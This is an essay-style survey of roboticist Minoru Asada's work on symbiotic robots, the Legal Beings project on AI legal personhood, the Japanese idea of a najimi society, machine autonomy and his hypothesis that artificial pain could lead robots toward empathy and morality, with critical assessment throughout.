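# Minoru Asada on symbiotic intelligent systems and the ethics of living with robots

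## Asada and the Osaka center for symbiotic intelligent systems

Minoru Asada is a Japanese roboticist who has spent his career at Osaka University. His main subject is how minds develop, which he studies by building robots that learn somewhat as children do. From 2017 he also studied what moral and legal standing robots should have once they live and work among people. Much of that later work took place at Osaka University's Symbiotic Intelligent Systems Research Center (the Center), which develops robots to share daily life with people, and in the Legal Beings project, which Asada led from October 2017 to March 2021 with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The project examined whether an AI system could count as a legal person.

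### Robots as models of children

Asada trained in control engineering, the study of how to keep a machine's behaviour on target, and earned his degrees at Osaka University, according to *Minoru Asada*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. He joined the university's staff in 1982 and became a full professor in 1995, according to *Asada Minoru*, Osaka University's record of his posts. He has been a specially appointed professor there since April 2019 and also vice-president of the International Professional University of Technology in Osaka since April 2021.

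Some of his engineering work was for RoboCup, the international competition in which teams of robots play soccer. A soccer robot has to see, move and cooperate while its opponents act in unscripted ways, so it needs abilities that a factory arm doesn't. His other long-running programme concerned children. From 2005 to 2012 he directed JST's Asada Synergistic Intelligence Project, and in 2012 the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science appointed him to lead another project, on development from the dynamics of the nervous system up to social interaction.

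Asada calls this field cognitive developmental robotics. *Minoru Asada*, his page at the Osaka brain-research institute CiNet, describes the field's core ideas as physical embodiment and social interaction, meaning that a mind develops through having a body and interacting with others. These ideas led to machines such as Affetto, an android child whose upper body is powered by air pressure.

The method is the constructive approach, which means studying a human capacity by building a machine model of it and observing what the model does. One example is the study of toddlers' "scale errors," such as seriously trying to climb into a toy car. In a 2019 paper that Osaka University lists among Asada's publications, Beata Grzyb, Yukie Nagai, Asada and three colleagues used a computational model of how children learn to associate objects with actions. They concluded that scale errors are a natural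 consequence of that learning, which would mean that no separate defect in the child is needed to explain them.

A model of this kind can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour, but not, on its own, that children use that mechanism. This is harder still to establish for a capacity like empathy, because people disagree about what would count as having it. Asada has still applied the method to empathy, hypothesising that a robot able to feel pain might develop empathy and then morality.

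### The Center and its ten-year plan

The Symbiotic Intelligent Systems Research Center is a response to Japan's low birth rate and its large and growing share of old people. According to its *Overview*, the country needs robot and media technologies to make up for the resulting loss of quality of life. The Center mainly envisions robots that talk with people and help with the activities of daily living. The other half of its mission is to use these robots to study human intelligence, intention, consciousness and social relationships.

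Five groups divide the work:

- intelligent robotics, which builds androids and partner robots;
- cognitive science and neuroscience, which uses those robots to study intelligence and embodiment;
- sensing, which measures how people and machines behave together;
- information networks, which develops the tools for such experiments in society;
- sociology, ethics and philosophy, which places the experiments in their social context and takes up the problems of a society where people and robots live together.

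The Center's *Organization* page lists 28 people in the robotics group, including Asada, and only four in the group for sociology, ethics and philosophy.

The director is Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds humanlike androids, and the vice-director is Shigeru Kitazawa, who leads the neuroscience group. Asada is administrative director and sits on the management committee with Ishiguro and the five group leaders. The committee runs the Center in line with research directions that Ishiguro decides. Asada also had the title of strategic adviser, either earlier or at the same time. The Center's *イベント アーカイブ* (its event archive) uses that title for Asada's retirement symposium in March 2019, and CiNet uses it too.

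Within five years, the Center wanted its androids and other devices to provide services and hold conversations in specific tasks about as well as people do. Within ten, it wanted people to recognise them as partners in specific everyday tasks, and researchers to be applying what they had learned to the sociological, ethical and philosophical problems of a robot society. Three rows of the Center's detailed timetable bear directly on Asada's ethical questions.

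| Capacity | Starting point | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and desire | Models linking perception to action | Robots with internal states of intention and desire | Robots that learn and update their intentions and desires |
| Consciousness | Hypotheses for measuring consciousness objectively | Hypotheses about a form of consciousness specific to learning robots, tested in robots | Hypotheses about human consciousness, tested in robots |
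| Social relationships | Several robots conversing with one another | Humanlike conversation that handles robots' multiple intentions | Conversation that updates intentions and desires, and a new field of social psychology |

If the count starts in October 2018, when the Center opened its website, the five-year goals were due in about 2023 and the ten-year goals are due in about 2028. There is little evidence of progress on intentions. Center researchers gave an android a conversation function driven by its own programmed intentions and desires, and people who talked with it found it more humanlike than the same android without the function. This result concerns people's impressions and leaves open whether a robot can acquire or revise an intention, which is the ten-year goal.

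Another project at the same university suggests that much of the theory is still missing. In April 2025, Osaka University (2025) set up a joint research chair on artificial consciousness with a private institute, outside the Center. Its first task was to develop a theory of how to build elements such as emotion into AI as inner motives. The Center's timetable had scheduled robots with internal states of desire for about two years earlier.

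The Center reports a robot that can express public and private self-consciousness, and a partial model of both. Expressing self-consciousness is much less than having it. One of the two main types of robot the Center plans is a machine that feels to people "as if they have desires, intentions, consciousness, and the self", a standard a robot could meet by appearance alone. That may be good enough for engineering, but anyone asking whether a robot can be wronged needs to know whether it has self-consciousness or only expresses it.

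Work on the social relationships row has moved at least past its starting point. At the Center's symposia in 2020, Kazuki Sakai and colleagues presented a system in which several robots discuss a user's preferences, and Takahisa Uchida and colleagues presented robots whose everyday talk draws on models of preference and experience. The Center remains active, and its home page lists a public science café for March 2026.

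### How law and ethics came in

Asada used the Center's international symposia to have lawyers and philosophers speak to roboticists. He opened and closed the 1st International Symposium on Symbiotic Intelligent Systems, held in Osaka in January 2019, and chaired its session on technology and society. There Tatsuhiko Inatani, a legal scholar at Kyoto University, spoke on regulating the AI industry through prosecution. Žiga Škorjanc of the University of Vienna spoke on European data protection, and Phillip Morgan of Cardiff University spoke on how people cope with driverless cars.

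A year later, the theme of the 2nd International Symposium on Symbiotic Intelligent Systems was how to design a symbiotic society. In his talk, included in the symposium's abstracts (2020), Asada argued that living things need pain to survive and that pain could be one of the sources of ethics. He then described the development of an artificial moral agent as a thought experiment, and treated the design of artificial pain as an ethical issue in its own right. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, both of Delft University of Technology, followed with talks on "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough control over automated systems to remain accountable for them. The meeting closed with a panel called "Android Meets Ethics".

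In November 2020, the Center held the 3rd International Symposium on Symbiotic Intelligent Systems online, with the Legal Beings project as a co-sponsor. The symposium was devoted entirely to responsible robotics. Asada chaired the opening session, where Ronald Arkin spoke about software architectures that make robots comply with legal requirements, and Atsuo Kishimoto spoke about Osaka University's new center for the ethical, legal and social issues of technology.

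Several of these guests came through the Legal Beings project. In the project's final report, *自律性の検討に基づくなじみ社会における人工知能の法的電子人格*, Asada explained why he thought existing law might not be enough. Lawyers had concentrated on making developers and users prevent bad outcomes, either by holding them liable or by strictly controlling risky technology in advance. But nobody controls each step of an AI system that adjusts its rules as it communicates with people, and some bad outcomes will happen whatever its makers do. If the law keeps distributing blame in the old way, it may end up restricting development itself. The project therefore asked whether, and on what conditions, AI could join the "legal beings" who bear responsibility and apply legal norms. Its aim was a najimi society, in which people and machines have grown familiar and cooperate as trusting partners.

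Asada led the project's group on autonomy. Yuji Kawai of Osaka University led a second group, which ran experiments with robots and surveyed the public, and Inatani led the legal group. The three leaders had 22 named collaborators, including specialists in criminal, constitutional, insurance and Roman law, two practising lawyers, and Ishiguro. Inatani's group took over a planned strand on legal personality when the researcher responsible for it changed.

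Two outside partners ran sister projects. Kazuya Matsuura of Toyo University studied responsibility between citizens and autonomous machines, and Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology studied whom people see as the author of an action once they have grown used to a system. The team worked with both of them and Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, to show visitors films of invented robot accidents and ask who was to blame. In October 2018 Asada and Inatani travelled to the Netherlands to meet the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek at Twente, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci at Delft.

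The project's most visible product for engineers was a special issue of the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan in January 2020, on philosophy, psychology and law for a society of humans and robots. Asada, Matsuura and a third author wrote on autonomy and action, Kawai and Yoshida were among the psychologists, and Inatani was among the lawyers who covered robot accidents. The project also commissioned a short story from the novelist Hideaki Sena, who interviewed its members before writing *鼓動* ("Heartbeat"), a story about robot ethics set in the near future. Asada considered the combination unique for an engineering journal.

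Asada was well placed to sustain such work because he served the Robotics Society of Japan during the project, as vice-president for eighteen months and as president for two years. In April 2020 the society founded a research committee on the law and ethics of robots, with Inatani as chair. *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (Inatani and Asada, 2021), the committee's first annual report, lists its twelve members, including Asada, Kawai, Sena and the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi. At the June 2020 meeting Asada and Inatani argued that engineers themselves should practise the ethical and democratic design that Verbeek recommends, and that technical standards could help. Asada was also preparing a new category of papers in the humanities and social sciences within the society.

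The pandemic forced the project to cancel a workshop for its foreign contacts in Vienna in March 2020. Asada, Inatani, Morgan and the French roboticist Raja Chatila instead held one online that June, as part of ICRA, one of the two largest robotics conferences, and about 160 people took part. Asada opened it with a talk on autonomy in machines and humans. The Center's programme listed Chatila next, with a talk whose title called legal personality for machines technologically ungrounded and "morally flawed". Asada had chosen a co-organiser who rejected the idea his project was investigating. The project's own lawyers later concluded, on other grounds, that there was little need for that status at the present stage.

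### Robotics as a single discipline

All this organising reflects a view of robotics that Asada set out in a September 2019 lecture to the Robotics Society, where he called for the field to go beyond science and engineering and become "constructive human studies" (構成的人間学). JST's *ロボティクスと社会* (2021), a chapter on robotics and society that draws on Asada's lectures and writings, develops the argument at length.

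Asada argues that a technology whose side effects are negligible when few people use it can do lasting damage once millions do, and that no single discipline can foresee that damage. The Science Council of Japan had reasoned the same way in 2003 and asked for research that crossed disciplinary boundaries. Robotics already draws on many fields, but Asada thinks it isn't enough for them to exist side by side or overlap slightly. He wants a new "transdisciplinary" field that contains them.

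The chapter gives robotics this place because of its constructive approach. Psychology, neuroscience and philosophy mostly explain things that already exist, whereas roboticists design something and find out whether it works, so they can use robots to test other people's explanations and find new ones. The chapter traces the idea to the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held, against Descartes, that people verify a truth by making something, not by observing it. Its practical example is self-driving cars, whose legal problems have turned out to be more serious than their technical ones. The chapter argues that engineers should not leave the legal problems to lawyers, that they should consider the effects on society from the first stage of design, and that discussion with other fields should become routine. It adds that this discussion should begin between individual researchers,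 because formal alliances between learned societies tend to become empty.

The case for early cooperation is strong, but the Center's own plan includes applying results to ethical problems only among its ten-year objectives. The case for one discipline is weaker. Building a machine can test a claim about how empathy develops, but it cannot settle who ought to pay when a car kills someone, because that is not a hypothesis about how anything works. In the Legal Beings project, for example, Inatani's group reached its conclusion on personhood by legal argument, without needing a robot.

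Still, the groups did exchange ideas. Kawai's experiments on how people blame robots went to the lawyers, and the discussions that followed helped shape a successor project under Inatani, which began in January 2020 and deals with legal responsibility in a "multi-species society". Inatani also continued to write for roboticists. In *人・法・ロボット* ("Human, law, robot"), published in the Robotics Society's journal, Inatani (2023) looked for a system of government that evolves together with technology.

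## Familiarity, trust and Japanese culture

*Najimi* comes from a verb for growing used to something until it fits, which Japanese speakers use of new shoes and new neighbourhoods. A najimi society involves more than familiarity. JST's *Harmonious existence between humans and artificial technology*, a summary of the work of Asada's team and its two partner projects, defines it as one in which people and AI machines trust each other "as equal partners instead of one using the other".

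The definition rules out treating a robot as a tool, where the person decides and the tool carries out the decision. JST gives the example of a robot suit that supports its wearer's movements. The wearer and the suit move together, so after an accident it is hard to tell which of them made the mistake. A robot that takes over a carer's whole job doesn't fit the definition either, because it replaces the carer instead of working with them. Accepting robots isn't enough, because acceptance is only a human attitude and JST wants trust to be mutual. People can put up with a cleaning robot in a station without relying on it for anything.

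JST doesn't explain what it would mean for a machine to trust a person, and the experiments it describes measured only people's impressions and sense of responsibility. On a modest reading, trust would mean that the machine relies on the person to do part of the work. Michio Okada, a roboticist who builds deliberately "weak" robots, described something close to this in the magazine *アド・スタディーズ* (2022). When people see a robot vacuum cleaner struggling, they clear things off the floor, move the chairs and begin to feel that they and the machine are tidying the room together, although the two are hardly equal partners.

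The definition also fits poorly with JST's stated aim of a society in which each person can live with AI the way they want. Some people will want AI only as a tool, and a society that respects their wish cannot make partnership the rule for everyone.

### From duty to the life people want

JST's 2021 chapter on robotics and society presents the philosophy behind the idea. The chapter names no author and refers to Asada in the third person, so the wording is JST's. But it cites a chapter of Asada's 2020 book *浅田稔のAI研究道* for this part of the argument, and also draws on Inatani and the roboticist Jun Tani.

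Descartes separated the mind from the body and from things. JST groups Kant with him because Kant drew a strict line between human subjects and the objects they act on. Vico, who put making before observing, is on the other side with several later thinkers. Maurice Merleau-Ponty pointed out that the same body touches and is touched, which makes it both subject and object. Bruno Latour warned that advanced technology has filled society with mixtures of subject and object. Verbeek holds that technology shapes what people do and how they experience the world.

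Kant asked how people ought to be and answered with duties. JST argues that if technology keeps changing how people act and what they value, duties laid down from above will go out of date. People then have to keep asking how they want to be and revise their ethics as the technology develops. JST credits this change of question to Michel Foucault and connects it with virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character and a good life. Inatani recommends the same approach for law, with people continuing to ask how they want to live and changing the law to fit their answers.

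The argument works against a fixed rulebook, but it's weaker against Kant. His ban on using a person merely as a means doesn't depend on which machines exist, and JST's phrase about partners not using each other sounds much like it. A family may want a robot that keeps a confused grandmother quiet all day, but that doesn't settle whether they may treat her that way.

Verbeek also gives less support to the idea of partnership than his place in this account suggests. According to *The Robot as Other* (2019), an essay that applies his school of thought to robots, a technology can be a "quasi-other" but never a genuine other. Verbeek himself considers a car much less of an other than a horse, because a horse may disobey or take fright at a rabbit. A machine can therefore shape someone's life deeply without being a partner.

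### Soft bodies and artificial empathy

Asada's practical approach to building trust starts with the robot's body. Engineers have usually built robots from hard metal and treated the push and pull of human contact as noise, which the robot must cancel to stay on its planned path. In its chapter, JST favours soft robots, for which following an exact path matters less than handling contact flexibly. Softness makes contact safer, and JST expects this safety to lead to reassurance and trust. Softness also gives the robot more information. A soft hand presses against a whole area of a plastic bottle, rather than touching it at a few points as a hard hand does, and can adjust its grip. JST also hopes for soft robots that age and grow, and so settle in with people as Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics, does. The Japanese verb for settling in is the one *najimi* comes from.

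There is some evidence that the way a robot feels to the touch affects the personality people see in it. Hisashi Ishihara, Asada and colleagues (2021) identified at least four such effects in *ロボットの触り心地が性格の印象を変える* ("A robot's feel changes the impression of its personality"). One effect grew stronger when a person's first impression, before touching the robot, had raised particular expectations about communicating with it. The researchers hope designers will use the results to give robots a more distinct character. But a pleasant skin can change people's impression of a robot without any change in its behaviour. People have good reason to expect a collision with a soft robot to hurt less, but its softness gives them no reason to expect it to remember someone's medicine.

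The other part of the route is empathy, which Asada discussed in June 2016 at RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. In his slides, *人工共感* ("Artificial empathy"), he contrasted his outlook with that of Martin Ford, author of *Rise of the Robots*. Ford was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about the society it would produce. Asada was pessimistic about the technology because he doubted that more computing would lead to a different kind of machine, but he was optimistic about a society shared with robots.

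Asada used three ways of writing *kokoro*, the Japanese word for heart or mind. The Chinese character stood for the mind of a typical adult, the rounded hiragana script for immature minds and whatever animals have, and the angular katakana script for the imitation mind of a machine. He proposed building minds of this last kind to find out how a machine can evoke comfort and sympathy in people. He said robots should be partners to live with, and people should tolerate many kinds of machine mind as well as many kinds of human mind.

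Asada explained empathy through a doctor who works out what a patient is feeling and chooses a treatment that will relieve the pain. If the patient is the doctor's own child, sympathy can interfere. A model he built with Ayako Watanabe and Masaki Ogino in 2007 learned a simple version of this skill from parents' tendency to copy or exaggerate their baby's expression. The model linked each face it saw with its own internal state at that moment. After training, its internal states were arranged like human categories of expression. These links are useful for responding to people, but they don't show that the model felt anything.

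Asada also presented a brain-scanning experiment by Hideyuki Takahashi and colleagues on how people respond to different machines. Participants talked briefly with five kinds of opponent, including a humanlike android, and then played against them for money inside the scanner. Their impressions varied in how much an opponent seemed to have a mind and how much it seemed to read minds, and each impression was associated with different brain pathways. Asada interpreted this to mean that people facing the android took its point of view to work out its intentions and even its emotions, while an opponent that seemed to read minds made them attend to where it might be looking. So a short conversation and a humanlike body can change how people deal with a machine, though the experiment didn't test whether the machines deserved to be treated differently.

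Takato Horii, one of Asada's colleagues at the Center, answered a visitor who had asked why robots need empathy when many people lack it in Osaka University's *第１回大阪大学共生知能システム研究センター 【おウチで】サイエンスカフェ アディショナル Q&A* (2020). Horii said that a helpful robot may need more empathy than people do, because it has to notice that someone is hot before it can bring them a cold drink unasked.

### A care robot that only seems to feel

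Suppose an old woman lives with a robot that winces when she hurts herself and sounds pleased when she wakes, but feels nothing. If it has reliably noticed falls before, she may have good grounds to trust it to notice another. Empathy in Horii's sense, or in the sense of Asada's doctor, is a skill of this kind, which she can judge by results. But if she trusts the robot because she believes it cares about her, she is mistaken. Sharkey (2024) similarly argues in *Could a robot feel pain?* that feeling pain implies being able to suffer, and is different from merely detecting harm. Asada hopes that robots might one day learn real empathy through pain, but that wouldn't give the woman better grounds to trust today's imitation.

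Asada has been relaxed about imitation, at least on stage. In Momoko Kono's *Interview with Oriza Hirata, Playwright, about the Difference between Robots and Humans*, Hirata, who has produced plays with robots since 2007, recalls his first meeting with Asada. Hirata asked whether he could make a robot look as if it had abilities it lacked, and Asada replied that this was what he was looking forward to. Hirata used pauses and small wasted movements, such as touching the desk before picking up a cup. In a later shopping-mall experiment, he found that a guide robot was far more reassuring, though no better at giving directions, if it came into view, disappeared for a moment and then returned to speak.

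Unlike a theatre audience, the old woman has not come to see a fiction. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that it is unethical to build robots that make people believe the robots have minds. In the slides *ロボットと社会* ("Robots and society"), Makoto Kureha (2022), a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, doubts that users are really deceived, because most people say no when asked directly whether a robot has a mind. Kureha also finds too little scientific evidence for the fear that robot companions do serious psychological harm.

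One robot owner's experience supports the first of these points. For *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, Gray (2026) interviewed a retired man in Tokyo who had lived for four years with a LOVOT, a small robot designed for affection. He said he felt that it had a heart, which he understood to be "created by the computer". At first he worried about whether he could keep loving it, and he grew attached only gradually, which is about as close to *najimi* as a documented case comes. He also said he couldn't live without it. His case shows that a clear-headed owner can be deeply attached to a robot without being fooled. Many people who use care robots will have dementia, though, and this case doesn't show that they could feel a robot has a heart while still understanding that a computer created it.

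Attachment also gives power to whoever controls the robot. Kureha cites a warning by British researchers in 2011 that a maker could tell devoted owners that their robot has needs which cost money to satisfy. Yamazaki, a speaker at the Center's 2021 science café, raised a related problem in Osaka University's *第３回【おウチで】大阪大学ロボットサイエンスカフェ アディショナル Q&A* (2021). Yamazaki proposes robots that increase people's satisfaction by changing their wishes, and thinks this can be right if nobody is forced. But the engineers or carers who put such a robot to use have intentions of their own.

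Working for a company doesn't make a human carer untrustworthy, because she can refuse or report an order to sell her patient something useless. A robot that its maker can reprogram overnight can't do either, unless the maker has allowed for it. The old woman and her robot therefore can't be equal partners in any sense that protects her. More equality between her and the company would protect her, for example by giving her a say over updates and over what happens if the service ends. Inatani's proposal that everyone with a stake should help make and revise the rules would do more to achieve this than improving the robot's manners.

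### How Japanese is the idea?

Writers often claim that Japan has a head start in living with robots because Shinto and Buddhism have taught people to find spirits in things. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* gives typical examples: shrines devoted to dolls and needles, and Buddhist funerals for robot pets. Scholars call the attitude "techno-animism".

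Asada's case doesn't depend on Japanese culture. The main thinkers in the JST chapter's account, from Vico to Verbeek, are Western, and the argument doesn't draw on Shinto or Buddhism. Doraemon appears as an example of what designers might achieve. The Center wants robots in Japan for a demographic reason that could also apply in other ageing countries.

Other scholars do make the cultural argument. Nakada's *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida* (2019) connects Japanese views of robots with native traditions and philosophers such as Kitarō Nishida. In an earlier exchange, *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (2013), Nakada and Rafael Capurro discussed the split between subject and object, which JST's chapter also criticizes. Capurro said that Japanese life isn't based on this split, so robots fit into it more easily and people there don't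 see them as a threat. But he also insisted that a robot is a "what" and never a "who", so even if he is right about Japan, acceptance there wouldn't make robots partners.

The surveys that Kureha collected give the welcome itself little support.

| Year | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Japan, Britain and Ireland | Japanese respondents agreed more often that living and lifeless things have life or a spirit |
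| 2007 | Seven countries | Americans were the most positive about robots; Japanese respondents were less positive than expected |
| 2008 | Students in Japan, South Korea and the US | Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots; Japanese students had no strong image either way |
| 2014 | Students in Japan and Europe | Both groups were similarly positive, though Japanese students liked humanoid robots more |
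| 2020 | Students in Japan and the US | Japanese students were readier to agree that a soul can dwell in an object |

Japanese respondents are more willing to say that objects have a spirit, but on the whole they aren't fonder of robots. These findings are better evidence than the existence of shrines for needles. They are still a poor guide to what people think now, because several of the samples were students and the comparisons of attitudes to robots predate today's conversational AI.

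Kureha also doubts that the Japanese have a special closeness to nature that could explain such fondness. In the 1999 survey, more than 70% of respondents, whatever their nationality or religion, agreed that people, animals and plants are all fellow beings. In a 2015 comparison of four countries, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner to live with, while the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery.

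Praising Japan's supposed gift for living with robots can also do harm by making social problems harder to see. Kureha cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whose 2017 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* connects Japanese robotics with stereotyped roles for women and exclusionary nationalism. Kureha concludes that treating a robot rather like an animal is usually harmless but nothing to celebrate.

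Care work has tested Japan's image as a robot-loving country. In *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft?* (2022), an interview with Isabelle Prochaska-Meyer, the Japan scholar Cosima Wagner says the optimistic market forecasts for care robots all failed. Planners had imagined a two-legged machine that would do everything a human carer does, but this proved too complex, expensive and dangerous. Many of the products now sold as care robots are aids such as walking frames with GPS or beds that turn into wheelchairs. Wagner attributes much of the failure to engineers who build a prototype and take it to a care home without first asking what the staff need. A najimi society would have to begin by asking them, since nurses and carers would be living with the robots too.

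The newest evidence comes from people who choose to live with robots. During fieldwork in Japan in spring 2025, Gray studied Robot Friendly, a scheme that since 2020 has given blue stickers to shops and cafés that welcome customers' robots. Its founder has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014 and calls people like herself "Robot Partners". The LOVOT owner, an ambassador for the scheme, believes that Japanese people may be readier than others to treat a robot as family. Gray treats such remarks as the way enthusiasts explain themselves, not as proof of a single Japanese outlook. The scheme is itself evidence against a single outlook, since it exists because owners were staying at home, unsure whether a café would let their robots in and whether other customers would complain.

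## Whether robots can be autonomous and learn morality

Robots that live with people as partners need to make some decisions for themselves. Asada discussed how far they can do this in two 2020 papers titled *Rethinking Autonomy of Humans and Robots*, one in the Robotics Society's journal and one in English. He treats autonomy, the capacity to act from one's own states and decisions, as a matter of degree. He also hypothesizes that a robot could become moral through a process that begins with giving it a sense of pain.

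### A difference of degree

Asada concedes that robots only look autonomous, since they have no concept of self, according to the Legal Beings project's report for fiscal 2019. JST's chapter on robotics and society explains that people who make a decision have some representation of themselves and are sure that they are the ones deciding, while a robot has neither.

Asada then questions whether people are as autonomous as they think. His first premise, drawn from neuroscience, is that brain processes other than conscious will start people's actions, and that consciousness then forms the results into a consistent story. If that is right, people aren't purely autonomous either. JST's chapter adds that many people simply follow the manual and don't look very autonomous. Asada concludes that people and machines differ only in degree.

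The neuroscience is not settled enough to support this argument. The project's final report says free will is clearly a fantasy, while JST's chapter says more cautiously that results suggest it is. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move a hand, and many readers concluded that the brain had already decided. But in 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene used a model to show that the build-up could come from random fluctuations that happen to be high when a movement starts. Dehaene is also one of the scientists JST's chapter cites in support of the first premise. Experiments on pointless hand movements are also poor evidence about decisions that people think over for weeks.

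Asada's plans for robots also give conscious thought more than a minor role. He wants designers to build in reflexes as the counterpart of the autonomic nervous system, which automatically keeps the body stable and helps produce emotions. He notes the irony that this "autonomic" system doesn't produce autonomy in the dictionary sense. For that, he thinks a robot needs conscious, logical thought, which requires a concept of self. The robot would first learn an action consciously and, after enough practice, perform it without thinking. If people learn the same way, their conscious thought trains the processes that later work without it, and free will is more than a fantasy.

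The concept of self would have to develop too. Asada adapts a scheme by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, with three stages: a self that perceives its surroundings, a self that interacts with other people, and a social self with memories, private experience and a self-image. Nobody has yet worked out how to connect a robot's signals about its internal condition with a sense that it is the one acting.

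### Can only living things be autonomous?

The opposing view comes from biology. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing. A cell, for example, keeps making its own parts, including the membrane that encloses it. Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, used this theory to contrast living things with AI systems, which produce outputs for purposes that people have set. JST's chapter traces the claim that machines have no autonomy to a later volume that Kawashima edited, *AI時代の「自律性」* ("'Autonomy' in the age of AI"; Kawashima, 2019), which includes a chapter by Yohei Nishida on the autonomy of life and of machines.

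Asada replies that a strict biological definition makes it easy to deny machines autonomy but stops people from thinking further. He would rather try to design autonomy in machines and use the attempt to re-examine biological autonomy. JST's chapter adds that Varela and Maturana themselves simulated a self-producing cell on a computer in 1974. It also argues that the biological meaning fades at the level of a whole society, leaving a more basic kind of self-production that machines could share.

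The simulation shows that a computer can model self-production. But the program maintains only a simulated membrane, not the computer it runs on. A robot with a metal arm and a factory-made battery doesn't produce itself in either sense.

The reply about society doesn't do much to show that an individual robot can be autonomous either. Kawashima agrees in *未来技術の倫理* ("The ethics of future technology") that societies can be self-producing, because each communication leads to others. A convenience store keeps trading when another person or a machine takes over the till. But it is the trading that is self-producing, and the cashier and the machine only supply material for it. Kawashima's best example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs, each protecting its own funds, helped push the Dow Jones average down by more than 9% within minutes. Nobody could immediately control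 the market's movement, but that didn't give any of the programs purposes of its own.

The neuroscience is irrelevant to Kawashima's distinction, which would hold even if conscious will were an illusion, because a bacterium produces itself without any conscious will. The fact that neither people nor robots are perfectly autonomous also doesn't show that they differ only in degree. They may fall short for different reasons, and people could still have purposes of their own, which robots lack.

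Asada's position is easier to defend if autonomy means how much a machine can do without instructions. That clearly comes in degrees, and engineers and users need to know how much supervision a robot requires. An essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, also calls the either-or understanding of autonomy "largely useless". It adds that people often call a system autonomous because they can't foresee what it will do, which is a much lower standard than requiring it to decide for itself.

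Toru Nishigaki, an information scholar who discussed machine autonomy with the project in March 2020, asks who should be held responsible when an AI makes a wrong diagnosis. He argues in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* that answering this requires a deeper look at autonomy. A diagnostic system could work for months without supervision and still have only the purpose the hospital gave it.

### From pain to morality

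With his pain hypothesis, Asada tries to give a robot states that matter to it. In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, Asada (2019) proposed that a nervous system for pain could be the key to a conscious mind in a robot. The robot would go through five steps, with less evidence for each successive step.

| Step | What existed when the project ended in 2021 |
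|---|---|
| The robot has a pain circuit | A working touch sensor; a design for the rest of the circuit |
| It recognises pain in others through a mirror system | Computer models of mirroring, mainly for movements |
| It develops empathy | A conceptual model, with computer models of some parts |
| Early morality emerges | A thought experiment |
| It becomes a moral agent, able to do right or wrong, and a moral patient, able to be wronged | Conjecture |

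An earlier version of the list, in Asada's *Artificial Pain*, had a sixth step, in which people consider a legal system for robots and AI. Asada presented a shorter list at the University of Maryland in November 2023, with law as the fifth and last step. In the abstract, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind* (Asada, 2023), he described the numbering as "the order of my confidence". He was presumably most confident about building the pain circuit and least confident about the law, though he gave no probabilities.

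The pain circuit copies the human one, which handles two kinds of information. Information about the pain's location, strength and quality goes to the brain areas that also handle touch. How bad the pain feels and what it makes a person want to do involve other areas, including the amygdala and the insula. Ordinary touch can also block some of the pain signal in the spinal cord, which is why rubbing a bruise helps. In Asada's design, a robot would remember what it saw when something hurt it, and learn to avoid the danger or rub the sore place.

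The part that has been built is a soft sensor by Takumi Kawasetsu, Takato Horii, Hisashi Ishihara and Asada. It has four flat coils on a flexible circuit board, covered by silicone rubber that contains a disk with iron particles. Pressing the rubber moves the disk and changes the coils' electrical properties, and these changes are used to measure force in three directions. Hitting the sensor with a hammer produced a much sharper signal than rubbing it with a finger. The signal therefore distinguishes a blow from a stroke, but nothing in the sensor represents the blow as bad.

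The team also connected touch sensors to the child robot Affetto. Stranger Dimensions (2020), a website about unusual science, quotes the caption of a video in which Affetto winces when the signal to a sensor exceeds a threshold. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* describes the signal as one that would hurt a human. A wince shows people nearby that they are pressing too hard, but engineers could produce it with a simple rule linking a sensor reading to a facial expression.

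Other researchers had already given robots a form of pain. In 2016 Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin in Hanover designed an artificial nervous system that made a robot pull away from harmful contact. Maine Public's *AI?* (2016) relayed the concern that robots are useful in dangerous places because they don't feel pain. The Hanover team answered that these reflexes would make both the robot and the people working beside it safer. Asada instead wants pain to help robots understand what it is like for others.

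For this he relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. Yukie Nagai, Yuji Kawai and Asada modelled how such a system might arise in a baby. At first the baby sees too poorly to distinguish its own movements from other people's, so it connects both with its own motor commands. Those connections remain as its vision improves, so seeing someone else move still activates the commands for moving itself. This could explain how a baby mirrors movements, but it isn't enough to explain mirroring pain. Tania Singer and colleagues scanned people's brains while their loved ones were in pain and found activity in the areas for how bad pain feels, but not in those for where it is or what it is like. People therefore share the unpleasantness of pain, which Asada's sensor lacks.

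Empathy would then develop as the robot learned to separate itself from others. It would first catch other people's emotions without knowing whose they were. Later it would recognise an emotion as someone else's and understand what had caused it, and finally it would regulate its response, including towards people outside its own group. No robot has gone through the whole sequence, but models of some parts exist. In the face-reading model that Asada built with Watanabe and Ogino, for example, the internal states began as only pleasure and displeasure and gradually separated into happiness, surprise, anger and others.

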